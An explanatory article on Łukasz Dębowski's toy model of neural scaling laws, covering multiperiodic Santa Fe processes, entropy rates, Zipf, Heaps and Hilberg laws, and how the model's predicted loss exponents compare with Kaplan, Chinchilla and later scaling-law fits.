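# Łukasz Dębowski's "A simplistic model of neural scaling laws" and its multiperiodic Santa Fe processes

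## What puzzle did the 2023 manuscript address?

*A Simplistic Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2023) is a manuscript by the Polish information theorist Łukasz Dębowski about a regularity in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn to predict the next word of a text. When engineers give them more text to learn from, or more parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), the average prediction error falls roughly as a power of the amount of text or the number of parameters. Researchers call this the neural scaling law. Why it holds is still debated, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) describes the reason as unclear. Dębowski proposes a toy model in which a learner that only memorises is given text from an artificial source. The model is simple enough that one can work out by hand how the error falls.

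Dębowski works at the Institute of Computer Science of the Polish Academy of Sciences in Warsaw. He trained in theoretical physics and worked on the computer processing of Polish before taking a doctorate in information theory. Much of his research in that field concerns power laws in language. He posted the manuscript on the preprint server arXiv on 17 February 2023 and never published it elsewhere. On 25 May he presented it at the joint Math Machine Learning seminar of the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences and UCLA, with slides also titled *A Simplistic Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2023). In *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025), which reaches the scaling law by a more general route, he refers to the manuscript as an unpublished attempt. In 2026 he heavily rewrote and retitled it, keeping the artificial source but leaving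 out the model of learning. He calls the original "imperfect" in the new version.

### Cross entropy and the entropy rate

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. To score the model, one takes a text that was not in its training data, notes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms:

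cross entropy = −(1/T) Σ log Q(x_t | the m tokens before x_t)

Here Q is the model, T is the length of the test text, and m is the number of earlier tokens the model can use. A token that the model gave probability 1/2 adds 1 bit to the sum, one given probability 1/8 adds 3 bits, and one given probability 1 adds nothing. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

The test text has to be new because a large enough model can reach zero loss on the training text and still predict other text badly. But a model cannot store the right answer for every context. For GPT-3 (2020), the context length m was 2,048 tokens. Dębowski estimates that a complete table of next-token probabilities would need something like 10^10,000 entries, against perhaps 10^10 parameters, so the parameters can hold only a drastic summary of it.

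How low the cross entropy can go depends on the source of the text as well as on the model. The entropy rate h is the uncertainty per token that remains however much of the past one knows. It is the limit of H(T)/T as T grows, where H(T) is the entropy of a block of T tokens, meaning the average of minus the logarithm of the block's true probability. A fair coin has an entropy rate of 1 bit per toss. A source that strictly alternates heads and tails has an entropy rate of zero, because its only uncertainty is the one bit for which side came first, and that bit is averaged over ever more tosses. For a stationary source, one whose statistics do not drift over time, no model can have an expected loss below h.

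### The formula of 2020

The scaling law that the manuscript set out to reproduce comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. By the standard of 2026 these are very small models, and the numbers belong to the history of the subject. For N parameters and T training tokens, the loss followed

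L(N, T) ≈ [ (N₀/N)^(γ_N/γ_T) + T₀/T ]^γ_T

with γ_N = 0.076, γ_T = 0.103, N₀ = 6.4 × 10¹³ and T₀ = 1.8 × 10¹³. (A separate fit to the data trend alone gave 0.095 in place of 0.103.) The two exponents set how fast the loss falls in each resource, and both are small. If data are plentiful, halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters; if parameters are plentiful, it takes about 840 times as much data.

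Dębowski replaced this expression with a simpler one, the larger of two separate power laws:

L(N, T) ≈ max{ (N₀/N)^γ_N , (T₀/T)^γ_T }

The full and simplified formulas never differ by more than about 7 per cent, because a sum of two positive terms is at most twice the larger one, and 2 to the power 0.103 is about 1.07. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 22 billion training tokens, the full formula gives 2.31 nats per token and the simplified one gives 2.25.

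The simplified form also shows that the scarcer resource determines the loss, and adding more of the other does not lower it. For a given amount of data T, the best number of parameters is the one that makes the two terms equal. This number grows as T to the power γ_T/γ_N, or about 1.36, so ten times the data would require about 23 times the parameters.

The puzzle arises because neither formula has a constant term, so the loss goes to zero as N and T both grow without limit. Since the loss cannot fall below the entropy rate h, the formulas, read literally, imply that h = 0 for natural language. Someone who had read an infinite past would then know every following word with certainty.

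Kaplan and colleagues did not believe this. They saw no sign of the curves flattening, but wrote that the trends must level off at some point because language has non-zero entropy. They also noticed that their own equations eventually contradict each other. If one trains ever larger models in the way that makes best use of computing power, the predicted loss eventually drops below what the amount of training data allows. This happens at roughly 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token, and they conjectured that this loss might be a rough estimate of the entropy of language. They said these numbers could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Later fits included a lower limit on the loss from the start. The one that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 has a constant which, as *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) explains, should correspond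 to the entropy of text.

The missing constant could be an artefact of fitting a curve far from its floor. Dębowski leaves that possibility open, writing in his abstract of a "phenomenon—or an artifact". But he had more reason than most to take the literal reading seriously, since a claim that h = 0 had been circulating in his field for three decades.

### Three power laws of language

Under Zipf's law, the oldest of the regularities Dębowski works with, the probability of the k-th most common word falls as k to the power −α, with α near 1. If α were exactly 1, the tenth most common word would occur a tenth as often as the most common. The law fits the long tail of a vocabulary better than its first few ranks. In the word list for Shakespeare's plays that Dębowski showed at the seminar, "I" comes first with 21,557 occurrences and "that" comes tenth with 7,428, about a third as many. In models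 with infinitely many words, α has to exceed 1, because otherwise the probabilities would have an infinite sum.

Under Heaps' law, which many linguists credit to Herdan instead, the number of different words in a text grows as a power of its length, with an exponent below one. If the exponent is 0.8, a text ten times as long has about 6.3 times as many different words. Different words are called types, and words counted with repetitions are called tokens, so "to be or not to be" has four types and six tokens.

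In *Excess entropy in natural language*, Dębowski (2011) derives Heaps' law from Zipf's under idealised conditions. If a text has V types and the rarest occurs once, Zipf's law implies that the most common word occurs V^α times. If that word takes up the same share of every text, V^α is proportional to the length T, so V grows as T^(1/α). In real texts both laws are inexact, and the measured exponents do not fit this relation exactly.

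Hilberg's law is about entropy. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter of an English text from the letters before it, and estimated from their guesses how much uncertainty remained. In 1990 the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg redrew Shannon's graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, and about a dozen points fell roughly on a straight line. Hilberg concluded that the entropy of a block of n letters grows as the square root of n, and supposed that this growth continues indefinitely. The entropy per letter would then shrink to zero in proportion to √n/n, which is the original form of the claim that h = 0.

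Dębowski came across the idea in 2000, through physicists who had taken it up, and he and others separated it from the claim about h. In the version now in use, the excess of the entropy over its linear part, H(T) − hT, grows as T^β, with β between 0 and 1. If β is 1/2, a text a hundred times as long has ten times the excess. The entropy rate h can take any value, because it does not affect the information that two neighbouring blocks of length T share. That information is 2H(T) − H(2T). Substituting H(T) = hT + AT^β, with A a constant, cancels the terms in h and leaves (2 − 2^β)AT^β. A text can therefore obey Hilberg's law even if every token in it carries some irreducible uncertainty.

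*Hilberg's Conjecture* (Dębowski, 2014) reviews a result that the law's power-law growth of entropy implies the power-law growth of vocabulary found in texts. The law also resembles neural scaling when entropy is divided by the number of tokens, T. The excess per token, H(T)/T − h, falls as T to the power −(1 − β), so entropy per token follows a power law in the amount of text, plus a floor of h. This made the scaling curves of 2020 look familiar to somebody with Dębowski's background.

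### Is the entropy rate of language zero?

The usual figure from Shannon's work, about 1 bit per letter, counts against Hilberg. The manuscript cites it as common knowledge that many others have since confirmed. It is a good reason to expect h > 0, but it is not a firm lower bound. The web text of Kaplan and colleagues has 4.3 characters per token, so the 2.31 nats per token that their formula gives for a 1.5-billion-parameter model come to roughly 0.78 bits per character. The comparison is loose because the texts and character sets differ, but it illustrates a general difficulty. Any model's loss bounds h only from above, and a better model may always lower the bound.

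Hilberg's evidence is much weaker. Shannon's data stop at about 100 letters. Between 100 letters and a million, a square-root term grows a hundredfold and a linear term ten-thousandfold, so a linear term too small to notice in Shannon's data could still dominate at the length of a book. Dębowski now calls the evidence "meager". He and others later estimated β by running compression programs on corpora of up to billions of tokens, and got values nearer 0.8 than Hilberg's 0.5. In 2011 Dębowski wrote that Shannon's guessing method is imprecise for long contexts and that the results depend heavily on the text. He also considered it unrealistic to assume that text is completely predictable from its past, but said he might be wrong.

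Dębowski's own measurements have given conflicting evidence on whether the entropy rate h is zero. A study of compressed corpora that he published with Takahira and others in 2016 supported h > 0, while his 2015 work on repetition supported h = 0. The 2015 work measured the longest string that occurs at least twice in a text. In a record of coin tosses, this length grows only as the logarithm of the record's length, but in written texts he found growth closer to the cube of the logarithm. One would expect that much repetition from a source with very little fresh randomness. Even so, in *Regular Hilberg Processes* (2015), which constructed a class of sources that combine such repetition with a zero entropy rate, Dębowski judged that the condition forcing h to zero probably fails for natural language.

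By 2023 Dębowski no longer took a side on whether the entropy rate h of language is zero. The manuscript gives two reasons, neither of which depends on a particular measurement. First, a curve fitted to finite models and finite corpora is weak support for a claim about infinite ones, especially a claim that amounts to determinism in language. Second, according to algorithmic information theory, compressing a text proves that it contained regularities, but no procedure can prove that what remains is truly random, since a better method might compress it further. Experiments can therefore keep lowering the estimate of h without settling whether it is zero. Dębowski remarks that the stake is high and that it is "wiser to stay agnostic".

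I find no contradiction between that stance and a model built on h = 0, but the reasoning needs spelling out.

If a source has an entropy rate h > 0, no learner's loss can fall below h, so the 2020 formula cannot hold exactly. A source that reproduces the formula exactly must have h = 0. Dębowski grants that this is a strong philosophical assumption for real data and adopts it only for the thought experiment. His earlier toy sources, the Santa Fe processes, usually chose part of every token at random and so had a positive entropy rate. The sources in *Regular Hilberg Processes* had a zero entropy rate, but their construction was much more complicated. He still needed a simple source that chose what to mention next without a new random draw each time.

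## How does a multiperiodic Santa Fe process generate text?

Each token of a Santa Fe process is a pair made of a natural number and a bit, that is, a 0 or a 1. The bits come from a fixed list. Imagine that somebody tosses a fair coin forever before the text begins and writes down the results as Z_1, Z_2, Z_3 and so on. If the token at time t carries the number K_t, its bit is a copy of the entry at that place in the list:

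X_t = (K_t, Z_{K_t})

If the list begins 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, then the token is (3, 1) whenever the number 3 comes up, and (3, 0) never appears in the text. Dębowski calls the list of bits the knowledge and the sequence of numbers the narration.

These names come from reading each token as a statement. The token (3, 1) means that fact number 3 is true, and a text is a series of such statements. The statements never contradict each other, because two statements about the same fact copy the same entry. The store of facts is infinite, so a finite text reveals only a small part of it. Dębowski points out that each bit adds to the uncertainty only once. The first time number 3 comes up, its bit is as uncertain as a coin toss, and after that the reader knows it.

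Dębowski dates the idea to August 2002 in *Is Natural Language a Perigraphic Process?* (2017). The name presumably refers to the Santa Fe Institute, one of three places where he completed important constructions, according to the acknowledgment in *On the Vocabulary of Grammar-Based Codes and the Logical Consistency of Texts* (2008). Marcus Hutter later came up with the same process independently.

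### Why independent draws leave a positive entropy rate

In the usual version, the narration is a memoryless source that draws each number independently from Zipf's law with exponent α. Such a text obeys Hilberg's law with β = 1/α. But its entropy rate is positive, because even a reader who knows every fact cannot tell which one will come up next. With α = 2, the choice of number carries about 2.36 bits per token. The facts add very little. A text of a million tokens mentions about 1,400 different numbers on average, so it holds about 1,400 bits of knowledge, compared with 2.36 million bits of narration.

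In any stationary narration, the number of types grows more slowly than the text, so the knowledge per token tends to zero. A Santa Fe process therefore has the same entropy rate h as its narration. For h to be zero, the narration must be asymptotically deterministic, meaning that a reader who has seen enough of it can predict the next number almost perfectly.

Dębowski had already built sources with zero entropy rate, the random hierarchical association processes of *Regular Hilberg Processes*. The construction starts with a few symbols. Some of their possible pairs, chosen at random, form a pool of two-symbol blocks. Random pairs of these blocks form a pool of four-symbol blocks, and so on. The text is a chain of blocks from successive pools. If the pool for length m holds only about exp(m^β) blocks, a vanishing fraction of all possible ones, the entropy rate is zero. But a reader who does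 not know the pools has to learn them from the text, and for that reader the entropy of a block still grows almost in proportion to its length. Dębowski calls the construction "ridiculously involved" in *Multiperiodic Processes*, the 2026 rewriting of the manuscript.

### The Infinite Clock

For a simpler narration, Dębowski generalised the sequence 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4, and so on, which Kalociński and Steifer had used in 2019 to prove a negative result about prediction. In that sequence, 1 fills every second place, 2 fills every second place that remains, 3 fills every second place left after that, and the pattern continues. In a multiperiodic sequence, each number k has its own period π_k and fills every π_k-th place left by the smaller numbers. In Dębowski's main case the periods grow linearly, with π_k = 1 + ⌈ck⌉, where c is a positive constant and the brackets mean rounding up. With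 c = 1, the periods are 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on.

An algorithm called the Infinite Clock produces the sequence. (At the seminar Dębowski called it the "Infinite Prague Jewish Clock", presumably after the clock on Prague's Jewish Town Hall, whose hands run anticlockwise.) The clock has infinitely many hands, one for each natural number. Hand k points to a value between 1 and π_k, and its starting value is the seed σ_k. To produce one token:

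1. Look at hand 1.
2. If the hand points to a value above 1, move it down by one and look at the next hand.
3. If the hand points to 1, output the number of that hand, set it back to its period, and stop. The hands further along stay where they are.

The table below shows the first ten tokens when c = 1 and every seed equals 1, along with the position of the hands before each token.

| Token | Hand 1 | Hand 2 | Hand 3 | Hand 4 | Hand 5 | Output |
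|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

At the sixth token, for instance, hands 1 and 2 each move from 2 to 1, hand 3 moves from 4 to 3, and hand 4 already points to 1, so the output is 4. With the earlier list of bits, the text begins (1, 0), (2, 1), (1, 0), (3, 1), (1, 0), (4, 0). Once the seeds are set, the narration is deterministic.

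The same sequence appears in a solitaire board game studied by Broline and Loeb in *The Combinatorics of Mancala-Type Games*, in which the player wins by emptying pits of stones. To build the winning positions backwards, one finds the first empty pit, pit k, puts k stones in it, and takes one stone from each pit before it. This procedure is the same as the clock with c = 1 if a pit with s stones stands for a hand at s + 1.

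### From periods to Zipf's and Heaps' laws

Let f_k, the tail frequency, be the long-run share of tokens whose number is k or more. Every number is at least 1, so f_1 = 1. The number 1 takes one place in every π_1, which leaves a share of (π_1 − 1)/π_1 for all the others. Of those places the number 2 takes one in every π_2, and so on. Hence

f_k = (π_1 − 1)/π_1 × (π_2 − 1)/π_2 × … × (π_{k−1} − 1)/π_{k−1}

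For c = 1 this is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (k − 1)/k, which simplifies to 1/k. The share of the number k is f_k − f_{k+1} = 1/k − 1/(k + 1) = 1/(k(k + 1)). So half of all tokens carry the number 1, a sixth carry 2 and a twelfth carry 3. For large k the share falls as 1/k², which is Zipf's law with α = 2.

For other values of c the product is less simple, but its logarithm still gives the exponent. The logarithm of each factor, 1 − 1/π_j, is close to −1/(cj). These terms add up to about −(ln k)/c, so f_k falls as k^(−1/c). The share of k is the difference between two neighbouring values of f, so it falls one power of k faster, as k^(−(c+1)/c). This is Zipf's law with α = (c + 1)/c. A larger c brings α closer to 1, and c = 4 gives α = 1.25.

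The linear growth of the periods makes f_k follow a power law. If all periods are equal, f_k falls exponentially and the number of types grows only as the logarithm of the text's length. Dębowski also considered periods that grow as a power of k. If that power is below one, f_k still falls faster than any power law. If it is above one, f_k levels off above zero, so a fixed share of the tokens would have to carry numbers larger than any finite number. Linear growth is the boundary between these two cases.

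Heaps' law depends on when each number first appears. A number with a share of k^(−(c+1)/c) that recurs fairly regularly should appear within about k^((c+1)/c) tokens, so T tokens should contain about T^(c/(c+1)) types. Dębowski derived these exponents by approximation in the 2023 manuscript, so he checked them with a small simulation. He set all seeds to 1 and counted the types in three sequences, with c = 0.5, 1 and 2, for which the predicted exponents are 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3. He fitted only the constant of proportionality to the data, and the counts agreed well with the predictions.

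The rewritten paper proves the law for random seeds as well, so the simulation is now only an illustration. For any choice of seeds, k must appear among the first π_k tokens that carry k or a larger number, which limits how late it can first appear. A separate argument limits how many rarer numbers can appear early. The expected number of types therefore lies between two constant multiples of T^(c/(c+1)). For c = 1 with all seeds equal to 1, Broline and Loeb had already found the constant by proving that n first appears after about n²/π tokens, so a million tokens contain about 1,770 types.

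### What random seeds add

So far the narration is one fixed sequence. To get a random process, Dębowski draws the seed for each hand k independently and uniformly from its π_k positions, then runs the clock as before.

The search for a hand that points to 1 must always end, which requires infinitely many hands to start at 1. Hand k starts at 1 with probability 1/π_k. By the Borel–Cantelli lemmas for independent events, infinitely many hands start at 1 if the sum of all the 1/π_k is infinite, and only finitely many do if it is finite. With c = 1, the sum is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without limit, so the process exists. If the periods grow as k², the sum is finite and the process does not exist.

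The process is stationary, meaning its statistics do not change over time. Each step of the clock only rearranges the possible positions of the hands, so if all positions were equally likely before the step, they still are after it.

A stationary source is ergodic if, with probability 1, every infinite text it produces has the same long-run frequencies. Dębowski gives the example of picking a random book from a library and counting words such as "fossil" and "bijection". Their frequencies depend on the book's topic, and would even if the book never ended, so a source that picks a topic once, at the start, is not ergodic. A Santa Fe process with random bits is also not ergodic, since half of all possible texts contain (1, 0) and the other half contain (1, 1). If the bits are fixed in advance, only the narration can still make the process nonergodic.

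Both versions of Dębowski's paper state that the multiperiodic narration is ergodic, but this is wrong for c = 1. If the 1s are deleted from such a narration, every third place holds a 2, with two other places between consecutive 2s. The number 3 takes every fourth of these other places, so it always comes directly after a 2 or always directly before one, depending on the seeds. In the full narration, the string 2, 1, 3 therefore has a frequency of 1/12 for half of the possible seeds and never occurs for the other half.

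The proof wrongly assumes that the clock passes through every combination of hand positions. Broline and Loeb had shown that of the 24 conceivable ways to fill the first three pits in their game, only 12 occur. The mistake removes one claimed advantage over the hierarchical processes, which are also non-ergodic. It does not affect the power laws, because f_k is the same for all seeds and the bounds on vocabulary and entropy require only stationarity.

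Dębowski acknowledges that the process is also not mixing. In a mixing process, distant parts of a text are nearly independent, but here the periods keep them dependent at any distance. With c = 1, anyone who sees the number 1 in the text knows that it will appear again exactly a million tokens later. Dębowski leaves open whether a simple mixing source can have a zero entropy rate and also satisfy Hilberg's law.

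### How much information a text holds

Only the seeds and the bits are random, and a finite text depends on a limited number of them. Anyone who has the text can work out the seed of every number in it. The seed of k is the position of the first k after all smaller numbers are deleted. In the narration 1, 4, 1, 2, 1, 5, for example, deleting the 1s leaves 4, 2, 5, so hand 2 started at 2.

Conversely, one can rebuild the narration from the numbers that occur and their seeds by running the clock with all the remaining hands starting at their highest values. Those hands had originally started too high to produce an output within the sample, and starting them higher only delays their first output.

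A text of T tokens is therefore equivalent to a list of its types, each with a seed and a bit. The bits alone contribute one bit of entropy per type. Describing a type and its seed takes at most a constant multiple of log T more bits. The entropy of the text thus lies between the expected number of types and roughly that number times log T. The logarithm does not change the exponent, so the entropy grows as T^(c/(c+1)). The entropy per token therefore goes to zero, and the process follows Hilberg's law with h = 0 and β = c/(c + 1).

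For c = 1, the narration of a million tokens is roughly 20,000 bits, about a hundredth of what independent draws with the same α would give.

### Dębowski's doubts about realism

Dębowski finds the split into knowledge and narration more plausible than the clock. He writes that a text can give the impression of a series of propositions about discrete facts, which one could number. But nobody knows how to do this for real text, and at the seminar he called it an open question whether such a decomposition can be computed at all. In the December 2025 paper, he presents it as an abstraction of meaning and "not as a literal generative model". He would like to replace it with conditions stated about the text itself.

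Another idealisation is that facts never change. If a fact is true on one page and false on another, the text has no Santa Fe decomposition, and real texts often contradict each other. This problem seems less serious, because a variant of the process allows bits to change. In this variant, the narration consists of independent draws, and a bit may flip each time the text mentions it. The exponent in Hilberg's law stays the same, but each type contributes less. If the chance of a flip is 10 per cent, each type contributes about 0.53 bits instead of 1.

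The rigid periods are the hardest part to defend, since no writer returns to a subject at fixed intervals. In the 2023 manuscript, Dębowski considers a defence borrowed from Aristotle, that form (the narration) is a function of essence (the knowledge), but calls it "totally unconvincing" without computational evidence. He suggests relaxing the fixed periods instead, by resetting the clock's hands at random or making them depend on each other, so that the output has bursts and lulls more like those of human talk. But random resets at a steady rate would normally make the entropy rate positive again.

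In the rewritten paper, Dębowski thinks multiperiodic processes are unlikely to be useful models of language because they are not mixing. He recommends them as test data for compression programs, entropy estimators and learning algorithms, where it helps to know the right answer in advance.

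## How does the loss fall with data and parameters, and do the exponents match measurements?

The learner in the 2023 manuscript only memorises. Dębowski gives it the periods in advance, which determine how the clock works and how common each number is. It memorises the seeds (the starting positions of the hands) and the bits from the training text. It stores two parameters for each number, one seed and one bit, and goes through the numbers in order until it runs out of memory or data.

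A learner with N parameters has room for N/2 types. From T training tokens, it uses only the types guaranteed to appear among them, whatever the seeds. For c = 1, Dębowski's bound guarantees that the number k appears within (3k² + k)/2 tokens, so a million tokens guarantee the first 816 types. Let A be the smaller of these two limits. The learner keeps the first A types and ignores any others in the text. When all seeds equal 1, the text contains more than twice the guaranteed number of types, but ignoring the extra ones does not change the exponents.

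After training, the learner keeps its parameters fixed and predicts new text by running the first A hands of the clock. When one of those numbers is due, it predicts the whole token with certainty and its loss is zero. When none is due, it gives each remaining token its long-run probability, which is the share of the number, p_k, halved for the unknown bit. The average loss is therefore

L = f_{A+1} ln 2 + Σ p_k ln(1/p_k), summed over all k > A

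Here f_{A+1} is the tail frequency, the share of tokens whose number is above A. The first term is the loss from the unknown bits, and the second is from not knowing which number comes next.

Both terms come from the tail beyond A, which falls as A^(−1/c). If parameters are scarce, A is N/2 and the loss falls roughly as N^(−1/c). If data are scarce, A grows as T^(c/(c+1)), and raising that to the power −1/c gives T^(−1/(c+1)). Hence

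γ_N = 1/c, γ_T = 1/(c + 1), and so γ_T = γ_N/(1 + γ_N)

The scarcer of data and parameters determines A, so the loss is the larger of two terms, as in Dębowski's simplified version of Kaplan and colleagues' formula. Parameters beyond twice the number of guaranteed types have no effect, so the largest useful N grows as T^(c/(c+1)). With c = 1, a model can use ten times as many parameters when it has a hundred times as much data.

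This derivation uses the Zipf tail and doesn't need Hilberg's law. Hilberg's law implies that no learner's data exponent γ_T can exceed 1 − β = 1/(c + 1) on this source, because no learner's expected loss can be lower than the uncertainty that remains after T tokens. (The manuscript's introduction reverses this inequality, but Dębowski states it correctly in the December 2025 paper.) Given enough parameters, the memoriser reaches this upper limit.

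### A version that counts errors

At the May 2023 seminar, Dębowski presented a simpler version in which the learner has the whole narration, including the seeds, and stores only one bit per type. It therefore always predicts the next number correctly and can only get the bit wrong. For types it has not stored, it predicts 0, which is wrong half the time, so its error rate is half the tail frequency.

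With c = 1 and all seeds equal to 1, the number 8 first appears at token 22, after the numbers 1 to 7 have all appeared. A learner trained on those 22 tokens doesn't know the numbers from 9 upwards, which make up f_9 = 1/9 of all later tokens, so its error rate is 1/18. If the learner can store only three bits, it doesn't know the numbers from 4 upwards, and its error rate is 1/8 however long it trains. The slides give half of f_8, or 1/16, for the first case, but the index should be 9 because the learner knows number 8.

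### Does the model reproduce the law exactly?

Dębowski's toy model reproduces the simplified scaling law only up to factors that grow more slowly than any power, although he writes in the manuscript's introduction that it does so "exactly". His symbol "∼" means that the ratio of two quantities' logarithms tends to 1, which ignores such factors. The cross entropy contains one because a rare number k adds ln(1/p_k) to the loss when it appears, and this amount rises with the logarithm of k.

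For c = 1 the share of number k is 1/(k(k + 1)), which makes the sum easy to compute:

| Types known (A) | Tokens that guarantee them | Error rate, simpler version | Cross entropy (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 155 | 0.045 | 0.681 |
| 100 | 15,050 | 0.0050 | 0.118 |
| 1,000 | 1,500,500 | 0.00050 | 0.0165 |
| 10,000 | 150,005,000 | 0.000050 | 0.0021 |

With γ_N = 1, ten times as many known types should cut the loss tenfold. The error rate falls by close to this factor from the start. The cross entropy falls by a factor of 5.8 with the first tenfold increase, 7.2 with the second and 7.8 with the third. For large A, the cross entropy is close to (2 ln A + 2.7)/A, so the factor approaches ten very slowly.

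In the cross-entropy version, most of this loss comes from not knowing what the text will mention next rather than from missing facts. At A = 10, the unknown numbers contribute 0.618 nats per token and the unknown bits 0.063.

The logarithm matters more when the exponents are as small as those Kaplan and colleagues measured in 2020. With c = 13, γ_N is 0.077, close to their 0.076. But when A is a billion, the loss formula has a slope of only about 0.050 on logarithmic axes. For the slope there to be 0.076, c would have to be between 9 and 10. A researcher who fitted a straight line to the toy model's own losses would therefore infer the wrong c.

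The figures in the table are also upper bounds on the lowest loss that a learner with the same parameters could achieve. When none of the first A numbers is due, the next number must be above A, but the learner's probabilities for those numbers add up to only f_{A+1}. Dividing them by f_{A+1} would make them sum to one. For c = 1, this lowers the loss from 0.68 to 0.46 nats at A = 10, and from 0.118 to 0.072 nats at A = 100. The corrected loss falls by a factor of 6.4 between A = 10 and A = 100, so the correction weakens the effect of the logarithm but doesn't remove it.

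### What counts as one parameter?

Dębowski leaves open whether his learner is the best possible for a given number of parameters, because the answer depends on what counts as a parameter. In this model, a bit and a seed each count as one parameter, but the seed of number k can take about ck values, so it holds more information as k grows. He suggests that it might be better to limit the joint entropy of the parameters, or the length of the shortest program that produces them.

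Dębowski also considers limiting the learner to a fixed number of internal states and counting the probabilities of moving between them as the parameters. The memoriser is then much larger, because it needs a state for every combination of hand positions. For c = 1 and A = 10, that means 2 × 3 × … × 11, or about 40 million states, instead of 20 parameters.

The scaling law also depends on whether the learner can keep learning during the test. If it could, and had unlimited memory, it would eventually see every fact in an endless test text. Its average loss would then tend to zero no matter how little data it had trained on, so there would be no scaling law in T.

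### The exponents of 2020

One constant fixes both exponents, so a measurement of γ_N predicts γ_T. Kaplan and colleagues measured γ_N = 0.076, which predicts γ_T = 0.071, below the 0.103 or 0.095 they measured. Accounting for the hidden logarithm does not close the gap, because the value of c that gives an apparent slope of 0.076 at A = 10⁹ predicts about 0.069.

The toy model's exponents differ modestly from the measured ones, but their order is wrong. In the model, γ_T is smaller than γ_N for every c, whereas Kaplan and colleagues found it larger. Their exponents imply that the number of parameters grows faster than the training text. A memoriser of this kind could never use such growth, because it stores two parameters per type and a text cannot have more types than tokens.

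Dębowski calls this "an important drawback" in the manuscript's conclusion. He suspects that information theory alone is too weak to explain why very large networks still generalise well, and that explaining this would require a closer account of what parameters are and how a network computes with them.

### Later measurements

The exponents in later fits describe only the loss above a constant floor. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted

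L(N, T) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/T^0.28

This is usually called the Chinchilla law, after a model the researchers trained using their own recipe. Its exponents are in the order the toy model predicts, and the predicted γ_T of 0.25 is not far from the measured 0.28.

That agreement disappeared when Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the same formula in *Chinchilla Scaling*, using 240 of the data points, which they recovered from the colours of a published figure. They got exponents of 0.348 for parameters and 0.366 for data, and a floor of 1.82. The original optimiser had stopped too early because Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them. Rounding the data exponent, which was originally 0.2849, also made the published fit worse.

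Given their standard errors of 0.02, the two new exponents are too close for the refit to show which is larger. But the refit does count against the toy model's relation, which predicts a γ_T of 0.258, about five standard errors below the measured value.

The most informative recent comparison comes from Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, because they fitted two formulas to the same runs. One is the additive Chinchilla law. The other raises the sum of the two terms to a power k before adding the floor E:

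L(N, T) = (a/N^x + b/T^y)^k + E

When data is plentiful, the loss above the floor falls as a power of the number of parameters, with exponent kx. When parameters are plentiful, it falls as a power of the amount of data, with exponent ky. The measurements come from 404 runs in an existing collection called Farseer and 134 new runs called SK-Grid. In the table below, the predicted γ_T is γ_N/(1 + γ_N).

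| Runs and formula | γ_N | Predicted γ_T | Measured γ_T | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.103 | none |
| Chinchilla, original fit | 0.339 | 0.253 | 0.285 | 1.69 |
| Chinchilla, refit | 0.348 | 0.258 | 0.366 | 1.82 |
| Farseer, additive | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Farseer, with power k | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| SK-Grid, additive | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 1.75 |
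| SK-Grid, with power k | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 1.14 |

In every row the measured data exponent is higher than the toy model predicts, though only slightly in the last row. The order of the exponents is less stable and reverses on the same Farseer runs when the formula changes. The exponents also depend on which runs are included. When Videau and colleagues fitted the additive law to only the Farseer runs that used less compute, γ_N rose from 0.27 to 0.39 while γ_T stayed at 0.24, below the 0.28 that the toy model then predicts.

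Their formula can also be used to test the toy model's claim that only the scarcer resource matters. When k = 1, data and parameters contribute separately to the loss. As k approaches zero, with kx and ky held fixed, the formula becomes the larger of two power laws, as in the toy model. Videau and colleagues found k between 0.31 and 0.45 on these two sets of runs, and their formula predicted held-out losses better than the additive one. So in these runs, a shortage of either parameters or data limits the benefit of adding the other, though less sharply than in the toy model. On the original Chinchilla data, k was much closer to 1.

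### Why the floor changes the exponents

Much of the gap between the exponents 0.076 and 0.35 arises because the first describes the total loss and the second describes only the loss above a floor. Under the refitted Chinchilla law with plentiful data, a model with 100 million parameters has a loss of about 2.61 nats, and one with a billion has about 2.17. Between these two sizes, the slope of the total loss on logarithmic axes falls in magnitude from 0.106 to 0.057. A pure power law fitted in this range could easily give an exponent of 0.076, even though the loss above the floor falls with an exponent of 0.35.

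This weakens the case for taking the 2020 formula as a target, since its small exponents and missing constant may both come from the same choice of curve. Dębowski warns in the rewritten paper that fitting a power law plus a constant can be numerically unstable, and the near-zero floor on Farseer is a good example. Videau and colleagues do not take that floor to mean that the loss would eventually vanish. Either a smaller k or a higher floor could explain why the curve flattens, and none of their runs is large enough to tell which.

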